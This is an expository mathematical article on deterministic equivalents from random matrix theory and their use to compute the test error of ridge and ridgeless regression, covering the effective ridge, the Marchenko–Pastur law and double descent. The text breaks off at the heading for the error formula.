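# Deterministic equivalents for the test error of ridge and ridgeless regression, and their use on deep linear networks

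## What does the theory compute, and why do classical formulas fail?

Ridge regression fits a linear function to data by least squares, with a penalty on large weights. The simplest classical formulas for its error on new data assume many more samples than variables. Machine learning problems often have about as many variables as samples, or more, and these formulas can then underestimate the error by a factor of ten or more.

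Physicists and statisticians have since found formulas that stay accurate in that regime. The formulas come from random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries. They use deterministic equivalents, which are fixed matrices that can replace random ones because they give the same traces and projections. The formulas give the test error from the sample size, the noise level, the covariance of the inputs and the true weights, without simulation.

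### The regression model

A training set holds n samples. Each sample has an input x, a vector of d numbers with mean zero, and a label

y = w*ᵀx + ε,

where w* is the unknown vector of true weights and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The inputs form the rows of an n × d matrix X, and the labels form a vector y. Two covariance matrices matter. The population covariance Σ = 𝔼[xxᵀ] belongs to the distribution of the inputs, and the sample covariance Σ̂ = XᵀX/n is its estimate from the training set.

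Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise ‖y − Xw‖²/n + λ‖w‖². The number λ > 0 is the ridge, and the solution is

ŵ = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy/n.

Ridgeless regression is the limit of ridge regression as λ goes to zero. When d is smaller than n, this is ordinary least squares. When d exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training labels exactly (interpolate them), and the limit is the one with the smallest norm. For example, given a single sample with x = (1, 2) and y = 5, every w with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits exactly. The ridge solution is (1, 2) · 5/(5 + λ), which is about (0.83, 1.67) at λ = 1 and tends to (1, 2), the shortest vector on that line, as λ goes to zero.

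Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, recall that gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero with a small enough step, converges to the minimum-norm least-squares solution, even though the loss has no term for the norm. Each step adds a combination of training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs, which contains only one least-squares solution.

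### The exact error

The quantity to predict is the excess test error E, the expected squared gap between the fitted prediction and the noise-free target on a new input:

E = 𝔼[(xᵀŵ − xᵀw*)²] = 𝔼[(ŵ − w*)ᵀΣ(ŵ − w*)].

Against noisy test labels the error is E + σ².

Substituting y = Xw* + ε into the ridge solution splits the error in the weights into two pieces:

w* − ŵ = λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹w* − (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Xᵀε/n.

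The noise has mean zero and is independent of the inputs, so the cross term vanishes on squaring. What remains, in the form that Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, use as their starting point, is

E = λ² 𝔼[w*ᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹w*] + (σ²/n) 𝔼 Tr[Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹].

The signal term, which contains w*, measures how much of the true function the fit misses because the penalty shrinks the weights or the data do not cover some directions. The noise term, which contains σ², measures how much label noise affects the fitted weights. Both expressions are exact for every n and d, and both contain the resolvent (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ inside an expectation over the random draw of Σ̂.

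That randomness is the whole difficulty. Suppose Σ̂ were equal to Σ, with eigenvalues ηₖ, and let w*ₖ be the component of w* along the k-th eigenvector. The formula would collapse to two sums that anyone can evaluate:

λ² Σₖ ηₖ(w*ₖ)²/(ηₖ + λ)² + (σ²/n) Σₖ ηₖ²/(ηₖ + λ)².

As λ → 0, the signal sum vanishes and every term of the noise sum becomes 1, which leaves σ²d/n. The textbook estimate for least squares is therefore the exact formula with the randomness of the covariance removed.

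The randomness in Σ̂ does not average out, even though 𝔼[Σ̂] = Σ. The error depends on the inverse of Σ̂, and the average of an inverse is not the inverse of the average. For example, an eigenvalue that is 0.1 half of the time and 1.9 the other half averages 1, but its reciprocal averages about 5.3, because the small value contributes most of that average.

A positive ridge limits how much a small eigenvalue of Σ̂ can add to the noise term. With Σ = I, an eigenvalue μ contributes (σ²/n) · μ/(μ + λ)², which is at most σ²/(4nλ). This bound is 2.5σ²/n at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 0 there is no bound, and an eigenvalue of 0.003 contributes 333σ²/n. However, the signal term grows with λ.

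### Where the textbook estimate breaks

Ordinary least squares on Gaussian inputs is a case where the exact average has a closed form. Given X, the error in the weights has covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so E = σ² 𝔼 Tr[Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹]. For Gaussian inputs XᵀX follows the Wishart distribution, whose inverse has the known mean Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1) when n > d + 1. The trace of ΣΣ⁻¹ is d, and therefore

E = σ²d/(n − d − 1).

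*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives this proof in three lines. The answer does not depend on Σ or w*, so correlated inputs are no harder than independent ones for this estimator.

With d = 90 and n = 100, the textbook estimate of the error is 0.9σ², but the exact value is 90σ²/9 = 10σ². Reducing the error to 0.9σ² would require 191 samples.

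When d is close to n, the textbook value is far too low for every distribution of inputs, not only for Gaussian ones. Mourtada (2019) proved in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that the error of least squares is at least σ²d/(n − d + 1) whatever the distribution. The table gives the three quantities for n = 100, in units of σ².

| d | Textbook estimate, d/n | Lower bound for any inputs, d/(n − d + 1) | Exact for Gaussian inputs, d/(n − d − 1) |
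|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 98 | 0.98 | 33 | 98 |

At d = 10 the textbook estimate is good enough for most purposes. At d = 50, with two samples per weight, it is already off by a factor of two. The error can exceed the values in the last column when the inputs have heavier tails than Gaussian ones. Sudjianto and Burakov found in simulations that the Gaussian formula understates the error for such inputs in small samples.

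Mourtada also showed that, whatever the input distribution, least squares has the smallest possible worst-case error over all true weights w*, provided it has a unique solution. An estimator can therefore improve on least squares only by using some knowledge of w*, such as a bound on its length. With fewer samples than dimensions (d > n), the worst-case error is infinite for every estimator, so any finite error formula in this regime must contain w*. The theory therefore needs the signal term, although that term plays no part in the table.

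### The proportional limit

In the classical limit, d stays fixed as n grows. Then Σ̂ converges to Σ, the ratio between the exact and the textbook error tends to 1, and the error goes to zero. In the proportional limit, n and d grow together with q = d/n fixed. At q = 0.9 the exact error is 10σ² for n = 100, 9.09σ² for n = 1,000 and 9.01σ² for n = 10,000. It approaches σ²q/(1 − q) = 9σ², which is ten times the textbook value of 0.9σ². Collecting more data does not close this gap if the model grows at the same rate. Atanasov and colleagues give the example of a layer in a deep network, which can have several thousand activations, so the dimension of their covariance matrix is comparable to the sample size.

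In this limit, Σ̂ is a poor estimate of Σ even though each of its entries is accurate. Take Σ = I and n = d = 1,000. Each off-diagonal entry of Σ̂ is off by only about 1/√n ≈ 0.03, but the errors in the million entries add up along particular directions. As a result, the eigenvalues of Σ̂ spread over the whole interval from 0 to 4, although every eigenvalue of Σ equals 1.

When n = d, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂ tends to zero. Any d − 1 of the samples span at most d − 1 dimensions, so some unit vector u is perpendicular to all of them. Only the remaining sample x contributes to the sample variance along u, which is therefore (uᵀx)²/n. This is of order 1/n, although the true variance along u is 1, and the smallest eigenvalue can be no larger.

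The largest eigenvalue is the maximum of ‖Xu‖²/n over unit vectors u. If we fix u before seeing the data, ‖Xu‖ is close to √n and the ratio is close to 1. Choosing u after seeing the data to maximize ‖Xu‖ can add about √d to this length, so the largest eigenvalue is about (√n + √d)²/n = (1 + √q)², which is 4 at q = 1.

For general q, the Marchenko–Pastur law (1967) gives the full distribution of the eigenvalues μ. The nonzero ones lie between (1 − √q)² and (1 + √q)². With a hundred samples per dimension (q = 0.01), this range is 0.81 to 1.21, and treating Σ̂ as Σ causes little error. The range widens to 0.25 to 2.25 at q = 0.25, and to 0.003 to 3.80 at q = 0.9. For q < 1, the average of 1/μ over this distribution is 1/(1 − q). At q = 0.9 that average is 10, so the noise term σ²q · 10 equals the limit of 9σ².

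By the same law, the histogram of all the eigenvalues hardly varies from one large sample to the next, even though each eigenvalue is random. Traces of the resolvent hardly vary either. A formula can therefore use a fixed matrix in place of the random resolvent, with λ replaced by an effective ridge κ that solves a self-consistent equation.

### Double descent, and the models that the theory covers

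Much of the recent interest in the region around n = d comes from an observation about larger models. In the conventional picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve, falling as a model gains parameters and then rising as it begins to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, followed the curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model first fits its training data exactly. The error peaked at the threshold and then fell again, typically below the bottom of the U, a shape they named double descent. In one experiment they trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of random features. The peak came at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability, and accuracy improved beyond that. They saw the same shape in small neural networks and in random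 forests. The peak also appears when the model stays fixed and the sample grows, so more data can increase the test error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes this case, and reports of similar behaviour go back at least to 1995. Label noise makes the peak higher. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, found a clear peak in five-layer convolutional networks after replacing 20% of the training labels with random ones. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that the usual regularisation tends to remove double descent, and that scaling studies of language models generally do not show it.

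Three kinds of model connect this observation to the regression formulas.

Kernel regression is ridge regression on transformed inputs. A fixed map φ turns x into a long list of features, and the fitted function is linear in φ(x). Computing the fit requires only the kernel k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), the inner product of two feature lists, so the lists can be infinite.

A random features model is a network whose hidden layers keep their random initial weights, and only the last layer is trained. With those weights fixed, fitting the last layer is ridge regression on the hidden activations. As the hidden layers widen, the model approaches a kernel regression.

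A deep linear network, f(x) = W_L…W₁x, has several layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them, so it can compute only linear functions, whatever its depth. However, its loss is not convex in the layers' weights, and *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that its training dynamics depend on the depth.

The case for starting with a linear model is stronger than analogy. Write θ for all the parameters of a network and θ₀ for their initial values. If training moves θ only slightly, then

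f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where the gradient is with respect to the parameters. The right-hand side is nonlinear in x but linear in the change θ − θ₀. It is the regression model above, with the gradient as the input vector and the number of parameters as d. Very wide networks behave this way under a suitable scaling of their weights, and researchers call the regime lazy training. Hastie and colleagues add a further step, universality: the hypothesis that the error stays the same when Gaussian vectors with the same covariance replace the gradient features. Each step can fail separately, and a network that leaves the lazy regime breaks the approximation before universality even comes up.

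The hidden representations of real networks often change during training, whereas the regression formulas take the features as given. Hastie and colleagues warn that learning the features could significantly change how an interpolating model behaves. A peak at the same place in a linear model and in a network is therefore only suggestive evidence of a common cause. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in a linear model and in an 18-layer image network, and argues that one explanation covers both. A year later, Cheng and Spiegel still consider the deep case poorly understood. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the more modest and more defensible claim that ridgeless regression isolates one mechanism behind the peak, in a setting where the error can be calculated.

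That modest claim makes linear regression a first test. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) remarks that any complete theory of deep learning must also cover the simplified settings, so a theory of networks is wrong if it makes incorrect predictions for ridge regression. Deep linear networks are the next test, because their layers learn features but the function they compute is still simple enough for the regression formulas to apply.

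## What is a deterministic equivalent?

A deterministic equivalent of the resolvent G = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ depends only on Σ, n and λ, so anyone who knows these can compute it without drawing any samples.

### The definition

Let A be a random d × d matrix and B a fixed one, with one such pair for every size of the problem. B is a deterministic equivalent of A, in symbols A ≃ B, if in the limit of large n and d

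- Tr[M(A − B)]/d → 0 for every fixed matrix M whose largest singular value stays bounded, and
- uᵀ(A − B)v → 0 for all fixed vectors u and v of bounded length.

The convergence is in probability. Regression needs both conditions because the noise term of the test error is a trace and the signal term is a bilinear form, uᵀAv, with u = v = w*.

Definitions differ in which condition they require. Atanasov and colleagues require only the trace condition. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, a 2026 paper, requires the bilinear-form condition and notes that it implies the trace condition when the matrices are bounded. This is because the singular value decomposition turns Tr[MA]/d into an average of d bilinear forms. The converse fails because adding uuᵀ to A, for a unit vector u, changes uᵀAu by 1 but changes the normalised trace only by something of order 1/d. Stark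 and Dörnemann (2026), in *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices*, cover both conditions by requiring Tr[Θ(A − B)] → 0 for a class of fixed test matrices Θ, where Θ = I/d gives the trace and Θ = vuᵀ the bilinear form.

For example, when Σ = I, λ = 1 and there are twice as many dimensions as samples (q = 2), the deterministic equivalent of G is 0.707·I, so all its eigenvalues are 0.707. Half of the eigenvalues of G itself are 1/λ = 1, because the samples span only half of the dimensions, and the rest spread from 0.15 to 0.85. But both matrices have an average eigenvalue of 0.707, and uᵀGu is close to 0.707 for any unit vector u chosen before seeing the data.

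The vector u must be chosen before the data are drawn. A unit vector perpendicular to all the samples gives uᵀGu = 1, and one that points along a training input gives about 0.29. The definition does not apply to either vector, because both depend on the data.

Any particular entry of G is a bilinear form in two basis vectors, so it agrees with the corresponding entry of the equivalent in the limit. The off-diagonal entries of G are typically of order 1/√n, while those of the equivalent are zero. But there are about d² of these entries, and together they spread out the eigenvalues. The difference between the matrices as a whole does not shrink. In the example, its largest singular value stays near 0.56 however large n becomes.

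Multiplying the equivalents of two random matrices also does not generally give an equivalent of their product. In the example, the average eigenvalue of G² is 0.604, while 0.707² is 0.5. The test error contains a product of two resolvents, so computing it requires another formula.

### The central result

For the resolvent of a sample covariance, the equivalent is

λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ≃ κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹, where κ = λ + κ·df₁(κ)/n.

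The random covariance with ridge λ behaves like the population covariance Σ with a ridge κ ≥ λ, called the effective ridge. The degrees of freedom df₁(κ) = Tr[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹] equal the sum of ηₖ/(ηₖ + κ) over the eigenvalues ηₖ of Σ. Each term is between 0 and 1, so df₁ is a soft count of the directions whose variance exceeds κ.

The number κ appears on both sides of its own equation, but the equation always has exactly one positive solution when λ > 0. Dividing it by κ gives

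1 = λ/κ + df₁(κ)/n,

and the right-hand side falls steadily from infinity to zero as κ grows, so it passes through 1 once. The same line shows that df₁(κ) is always smaller than n. With n samples, ridge regression cannot resolve more than n directions.

Subtracting both sides of the central result from the identity gives a second form:

Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ≃ Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹.

The trace of the left-hand side depends only on the training inputs and the ridge, and the trace of the right-hand side is df₁(κ). Since κ = λ/(1 − df₁/n), we can estimate κ from the training inputs without knowing Σ.

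### Deriving it by leaving one sample out

Liao and Mahoney (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, give a short derivation along the following lines. By definition G(Σ̂ + λI) = I. Writing Σ̂ as a sum over the samples xᵢ turns this into

I = λG + (1/n) Σᵢ Gxᵢxᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over i = 1, …, n. The goal is to average both sides over the training set. The obstacle is that G depends on xᵢ, so the average of Gxᵢxᵢᵀ is not the product of the averages.

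The way around it is to remove sample i. Let G₋ᵢ = (Σ̂ − xᵢxᵢᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹ be the resolvent without it. The Sherman–Morrison identity, which gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a rank-one term, yields

Gxᵢ = G₋ᵢxᵢ / (1 + xᵢᵀG₋ᵢxᵢ/n).

Now G₋ᵢ and xᵢ are independent. The quadratic form xᵢᵀG₋ᵢxᵢ/n in the denominator has mean Tr(ΣG₋ᵢ)/n, and because it sums over many directions, it stays close to that mean. To see how close, put the identity in place of G₋ᵢ and take standard Gaussian inputs with n = 1,000 and d = 2,000. The quadratic form is then ‖xᵢ‖²/n, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.06. Removing one sample of a thousand hardly changes the trace, so every denominator is close to the same number, 1 + δ, with

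δ = Tr(ΣG)/n.

With the denominators constant, averaging is easy. Independence gives 𝔼[G₋ᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ] = 𝔼[G₋ᵢ]Σ, which is close to 𝔼[G]Σ. The identity at the start becomes

I ≈ λ𝔼[G] + 𝔼[G]Σ/(1 + δ), so 𝔼[G] ≈ (λI + Σ/(1 + δ))⁻¹.

Setting κ = λ(1 + δ) turns this into λ𝔼[G] ≈ κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹, which is the central result except that δ is still unknown. Since δ is a trace of G, substituting this expression for G into the definition of δ gives δ ≈ (κ/λ)·df₁(κ)/n. Hence λδ = κ·df₁(κ)/n, and adding λ to both sides gives the equation for κ.

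### What each step needs

The Sherman–Morrison identity is exact and needs only λ > 0.

Most of the assumptions are needed for the step from the quadratic form to δ. This step requires independent samples, and xᵀAx/n must approach Tr(ΣA)/n for every bounded matrix A that is independent of x. Yaskov (2015), in *The necessary and sufficient conditions in the Marchenko-Pastur theorem*, shows that for Gaussian inputs this convergence holds exactly when Tr(Σ²)/d² tends to zero. The condition fails if a few directions account for a fixed share of the total variance and that total grows like d. Stark and Dörnemann assume inputs of the form x = Σ^{1/2}z, where the coordinates of z are independent with mean 0, variance 1 and bounded fourth moments. The fourth moments matter because the variance of a sum of squares depends on them. The step fails, for example, when the overall length ‖x‖ varies randomly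 from sample to sample so that ‖x‖²/n does not approach a constant. *Radial Marchenko-Pastur laws* (2026) studies such inputs and relates the limiting eigenvalues to the distribution of the lengths.

The eigenvalues of Σ̂ can follow the Marchenko–Pastur law even if some quadratic forms do not concentrate. Yaskov recalls an example with covariance I in which each input is a Gaussian vector of length d/2, multiplied by √2, and a coin toss decides whether it fills the first or second half of the d coordinates, with zeros elsewhere. The squared length of the first half is then about d or exactly 0, so it does not concentrate around its mean of d/2. The law still holds because Σ̂ splits into two blocks, each with half of the dimensions and about half of the samples. However, it fails if we project the data onto the first d/2 coordinates, where it predicts the eigenvalues for a ratio of q/2 but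 the actual eigenvalues are those for q. Yaskov proves that, for inputs with covariance I, concentration of quadratic forms is necessary and sufficient for the law to hold for both the data and every such projection.

Replacing G₋ᵢ by G inside the trace requires the ridge λ to stay away from zero and the largest eigenvalue of Σ to stay bounded. The replacement then changes Tr(ΣG) by at most that eigenvalue divided by λ, which is negligible after multiplying by 1/n.

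The averaging step relies on all samples having the same covariance. If the covariances differed, each sample would have its own δᵢ, and a system of coupled equations would replace the single equation for κ.

The derivation so far concerns only the average 𝔼[G] and does not show that a single draw of G is close to it. Exchanging one sample for another changes Tr(G) by at most 1/λ, so n independent samples make Tr(G)/d fluctuate by at most order √n/(λd), which tends to zero. The true fluctuations are smaller. Stark and Dörnemann prove that the total error is of order 1/n for the normalised trace, 1/√n for a bilinear form, and 1/√(nr) for an average over r fixed orthogonal directions. At n = 1,000, these rates suggest errors of about 0.1% for traces and 3% for bilinear forms, up to constants. The bounds do not require the eigenvalues of Σ to approach any limiting distribution.

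### Solving the equation, and the Marchenko–Pastur law

Iteration solves the equation for κ: insert a guess on the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. For Σ = I, every direction contributes 1/(1 + κ) to the degrees of freedom, so df₁(κ)/n = q/(1 + κ). With q = 2 and λ = 1 the rule is

κ → 1 + 2κ/(1 + κ).

Iterating from κ = 1 gives 2, then 2.333, 2.400 and 2.412. Multiplying out the equation gives κ² − 2κ − 1 = 0, so the exact positive solution is κ = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. The equivalent of G is κ/(λ(1 + κ)) = 2.414/3.414 = 0.707 times the identity, which matches the example above.

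Close to the solution, each round multiplies the remaining error by the variance factor γ = df₂(κ)/n, where df₂(κ) = Tr[Σ²(Σ + κI)⁻²]. Here γ = 2/3.414² ≈ 0.17, so four rounds are enough for three digits. The factor is always below 1 because df₂(κ) < df₁(κ) < n, and the iteration converges from any positive starting point. The test error also depends on γ.

For Σ = I and general q and λ, the equation is the quadratic

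κ² − (λ + q − 1)κ − λ = 0,

and the average of 1/(μ + λ) over the eigenvalues μ of Σ̂ is κ/(λ(1 + κ)). This average, as a function of λ, determines the whole distribution of the eigenvalues. To read the distribution off, replace λ by −μ. The solution of the quadratic then contains the square root of (μ − a)(μ − b), with a = (1 − √q)² and b = (1 + √q)². Between a and b the product is negative and the root is imaginary. A standard inversion formula gives the density of the eigenvalues as the imaginary part of the average, divided by π:

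ρ(μ) = √((b − μ)(μ − a)) / (2πqμ) for a ≤ μ ≤ b.

In addition, when q > 1, a fraction 1 − 1/q of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. This distribution is the Marchenko–Pastur law. At q = 2, half of the eigenvalues are zero and the others lie between 0.17 and 5.83. This explains the eigenvalues of G in the example, because 1/(0.17 + 1) ≈ 0.85 and 1/(5.83 + 1) ≈ 0.15.

### The effective ridge as a threshold

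The second form of the central result has a direct reading for regression. Averaged over the label noise, the ridge solution is Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹w*, and its equivalent is Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹w*. Along the k-th eigenvector of Σ, ridge regression therefore recovers on average the fraction

ηₖ/(ηₖ + κ)

of the true weight. A direction with variance far above κ is almost fully learned, and one far below κ contributes almost nothing to the fit. At ηₖ = κ the fraction is one half. Atanasov and colleagues call κ the signal capture threshold for this reason.

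Take n = 100 samples with 10 strong directions of variance 10, 1,000 weak directions of variance 0.1, and a ridge of λ = 0.1. The equation becomes

κ = 0.1 + κ/(10 + κ) + κ/(0.1 + κ),

and its solution is κ ≈ 1.12, eleven times the ridge that we put in. The table compares the fractions that the fit recovers with those that the original ridge would suggest.

| Directions | Variance η | Fraction if Σ̂ were equal to Σ, η/(η + λ) | Fraction recovered, η/(η + κ) |
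|---|---|---|---|
| 10 strong | 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 weak | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

In the equation, the ridge contributes 0.10 of the 1.12, the strong directions 0.10 and the weak directions 0.92. There are too many weak directions for 100 samples to resolve, and their combined variance affects the fit much as a larger penalty would. The degrees of freedom total about 91, with 9 from the strong directions and 82 from the weak ones, even though the fit learns only 8% of each weak direction.

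The threshold κ falls as the number of samples n grows. Atanasov and colleagues find that κ scales as n^(−α) when the k-th eigenvalue of Σ scales as k^(−α) with α > 1 and the ridge is small enough. The n-th eigenvalue falls at the same rate, so the number of directions with eigenvalues above κ grows in proportion to n.

### Other routes to the same equation

Free probability, a theory of random variables that do not commute, leads to κ through multiplication. For Gaussian inputs Σ̂ = Σ^{1/2}WΣ^{1/2}, where W is the sample covariance of inputs with covariance I. Sampling thus multiplies the population covariance by noise. The theory attaches to each matrix a function, its S-transform. One way to define it is as the factor S by which we must multiply the ridge so that the identity matrix has as many degrees of freedom at ridge λS as the given matrix has at ridge λ. The S-transform of a product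 is the product of the S-transforms, provided that the two matrices are free, which roughly means that in the large limit their eigenvectors point in unrelated directions. The Gaussian matrix W has uniformly random eigenvectors, so it is free of Σ. It follows that Σ̂ at ridge λ has the same degrees of freedom as Σ at ridge

κ = λ·S_W, with S_W = 1/(1 − df₁/n).

In the example with q = 2 and λ = 1, S_W is 2.414. Atanasov and colleagues build their treatment of regression on this interpretation. Its advantage is that it also covers noise that does not come from sampling. For any other noise matrix that is freely independent of Σ, we can substitute that matrix's S-transform and leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

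The multiplication rule is a theorem, but it covers only traces. Atanasov and colleagues derive the equivalence of matrices by expanding the resolvent as a series, averaging each term over random rotations, and keeping the terms that do not vanish in the limit of large matrices. Their argument is in the style of physics and gives no error bounds.

The replica method comes from the statistical physics of disordered materials. It treats the training loss as an energy and computes the average of log Z, where Z sums over all possible weights. Since log Z is the limit of (Zᵏ − 1)/k as k → 0, physicists compute the average of Zᵏ for whole numbers k and then let k go to zero in the resulting formula. The method is not rigorous because extending the formula from whole numbers to zero is not justified in general, but it gives the correct answer for ridge regression.

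The cavity method, also from physics, removes one sample or variable and calculates how the rest of the system responds. It is the leave-one-out derivation without the error bounds. Adding those bounds turns it into a proof, and this is essentially the approach Stark and Dörnemann take.

The matrix Dyson equation handles expressions that are more complicated than a single resolvent. It replaces such an expression by one block in the inverse of a larger matrix L whose entries are linear in the random data. For the sample covariance, L has λI and −I on its diagonal and Xᵀ/√n and X/√n off it, and the upper-left block of L⁻¹ is exactly G. The deterministic equivalent M of L⁻¹ solves

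M = (𝔼[L] − 𝔼[(L − 𝔼L)M(L − 𝔼L)])⁻¹.

Working this out block by block gives −I/(1 + δ) in the lower right and (λI + Σ/(1 + δ))⁻¹ in the upper left, which matches the leave-one-out answer. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023), in *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression*, prove that an equation of this kind has a unique admissible solution for a wide class of matrices L. Their proof that the solution approximates L⁻¹ also requires bounds on L, data from a Gaussian source, and stability, meaning that a small change to the equation changes its solution only slightly. They know of no simple test for stability, so it has to be proved separately for each new application.

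All these methods give κ = λ + κ·df₁(κ)/n. The leave-one-out argument with error bounds and the Dyson equation are the rigorous methods for matrices. The free-probability and replica calculations are often quicker, and many formulas for new models were first derived with them.

### From eigenvalues to equivalents

In 1967 Marchenko and Pastur studied only the eigenvalues of matrices of the form A + XTXᵀ, where A and T need not be random. This form is more general than a sample covariance with Σ = I. Silverstein and Bai strengthened the result for diagonal T in *On the Empirical Distribution of Eigenvalues* (1995). Under some conditions on A and T, they proved that the distribution of the eigenvalues converges with probability one, provided the entries of X are independent and identically distributed with finite variance. They used the Stieltjes transform, the average of 1/(μ − z) over the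 eigenvalues μ, which at z = −λ is the normalised trace of the resolvent. Silverstein's *Strong Convergence of the Empirical Distribution of Eigenvalues* treated sample covariances with a general population covariance and showed that the Stieltjes transform of the limit satisfies an equation. Stark and Dörnemann write this equation for the n × n matrix XXᵀ/n. Its solution at z = −λ is 1/κ, so the effective ridge κ was part of this theory long before anyone used it to describe regression.

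These theorems describe a limit, so they require the eigenvalue distribution of Σ or T to converge as the matrices grow. The idea of approximating the resolvent at each size by a nonrandom matrix goes back to Vyacheslav Girko, who showed that its entries behave like those of a nonrandom matrix that solves a system of coupled equations. Girko's conditions were too restrictive for wireless links with several antennas at each end, where a random matrix with nonzero mean describes the strength of the signal between each pair of antennas.

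Hachem, Loubaton and Najim (2007), in *Deterministic equivalents for certain functionals of large random matrices*, relaxed these conditions and proved the equivalence for normalised traces. They also gave two reasons for working with equivalents. First, the expected trace is also deterministic, but computing it takes simulations that need more computation as the matrix grows, whereas the equivalent only requires solving equations. Second, a limit may not exist. They constructed a sequence of matrices whose eigenvalues approach one distribution for even n and another for odd n, and the equivalent is still accurate at every large n.

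Their theorem covered traces, but the signal term of regression needs bilinear forms. *On bilinear forms based on the resolvent of large random matrices* (2010) supplied an extension to such forms. Another proof, by Rubio and Mestre in 2011, became a common reference for the equivalent of the sample covariance. Stark and Dörnemann found that one of its lemmas is false in the generality stated. The lemma concerns the errors from the n leave-one-out steps, which should largely cancel in the average. These errors depend on one another because the resolvents share most of their samples, and the original argument does not control that dependence. Stark and Dörnemann give a counterexample to the argument and a separate proof of the equivalent for sample covariances, so the result that regression uses does not depend on the faulty lemma.

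## How does it give the test error of ridge regression?

The signal and noise terms of the exact test error each contain the resolvent G = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ twice, once on each side of Σ. The signal term is λ²𝔼[w*ᵀGΣGw*]. Replacing each λG by its equivalent, κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹, would turn it into κ²w*ᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²w*, which is only 1 − γ times the correct value, where γ = df₂(κ)/n is the variance factor.

In the example from the last section (Σ = I, λ = 1, q = 2), with |w*| = 1, the double substitution gives 0.5 instead of 0.604. The correct value is larger by the factor 1/(1 − γ) = 1.207. The missing 0.104 comes from the off-diagonal entries of G, which the equivalent replaces with zeros. If w* is the first basis vector, the signal term is the sum of the squared entries in the first column of G, and the diagonal entry contributes 0.5. The other squares are each of order 1/n, but there are about 2n of them,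 so their sum does not vanish as n grows.

The double substitution fails because both copies of G come from the same training set, so the chance error in one copy is multiplied by the same error in the other. The substitution would be correct if the two resolvents came from independent training sets, because the average of their product would then be the product of their averages.

### Turning two resolvents into one

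Atanasov and colleagues avoid the product by adding a small multiple of Σ to the sample covariance. Let J be a number and let

G_J = (Σ̂ + JΣ + λI)⁻¹.

The derivative of an inverse A⁻¹ is −A⁻¹(∂A)A⁻¹, so

GΣG = −∂G_J/∂J at J = 0.

The right-hand side contains only one resolvent. It remains to find the equivalent of G_J for small J and to differentiate it.

The leave-one-out argument works as before, with one more term. Averaging the identity G_J(Σ̂ + JΣ + λI) = I gives

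I ≈ λ𝔼[G_J] + (J + 1/(1 + δ_J))·𝔼[G_J]Σ, with δ_J = Tr(ΣG_J)/n.

This has the same form as the equation without J, so the solution does too:

λG_J ≃ κ_J(Σ + κ_J I)⁻¹, where λ/κ_J = J + 1/(1 + δ_J).

The extra term changes only the effective ridge. Inserting the equivalent into the definition of δ_J gives δ_J = κ_J·df₁(κ_J)/(λn), and the equation for κ_J becomes

λ/κ_J = J + 1/(1 + κ_J·df₁(κ_J)/(λn)).

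At J = 0 it reduces to the familiar equation for κ.

Now differentiate both sides at J = 0, writing κ′ for the derivative of κ_J. The derivative of κ·df₁(κ) with respect to κ is df₂(κ), which is where γ enters. Since 1 + δ = κ/λ at J = 0, the result is

−λκ′/κ² = 1 − γλκ′/κ², and hence −κ′ = κ²/(λ(1 − γ)).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because κ_J appears on both sides of its equation. A change in J changes κ_J, which changes the degrees of freedom, which changes κ_J again, and γ is the strength of this feedback. γ also determines how fast the iteration in the last section converges to κ.

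The derivative of κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹ with respect to κ is Σ(Σ + κI)⁻². The chain rule then gives the equivalent of the product:

λ²GΣG ≃ κ²Σ(Σ + κI)⁻²/(1 − γ).

Two functions of J can be close and still have different slopes, so differentiating an equivalence needs a justification. Here uᵀG_Ju is convex in J for every vector u, and when convex functions converge to a smooth limit, their slopes converge too.

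The noise term needs no J. Because Σ̂G = I − λG,

Tr[Σ̂GΣG] = Tr[ΣG] − λTr[ΣG²] = ∂(λTr[ΣG])/∂λ.

The equivalent of λTr[ΣG] is κ·df₁(κ), and its derivative with respect to λ is df₂(κ)·dκ/dλ. The equation for κ can be written as λ = κ − κ·df₁(κ)/n, so dλ/dκ = 1 − γ. The noise term is therefore (σ²/n)·df₂(κ)/(1 − γ), which equals σ²γ/(1 − γ).

### The error formula

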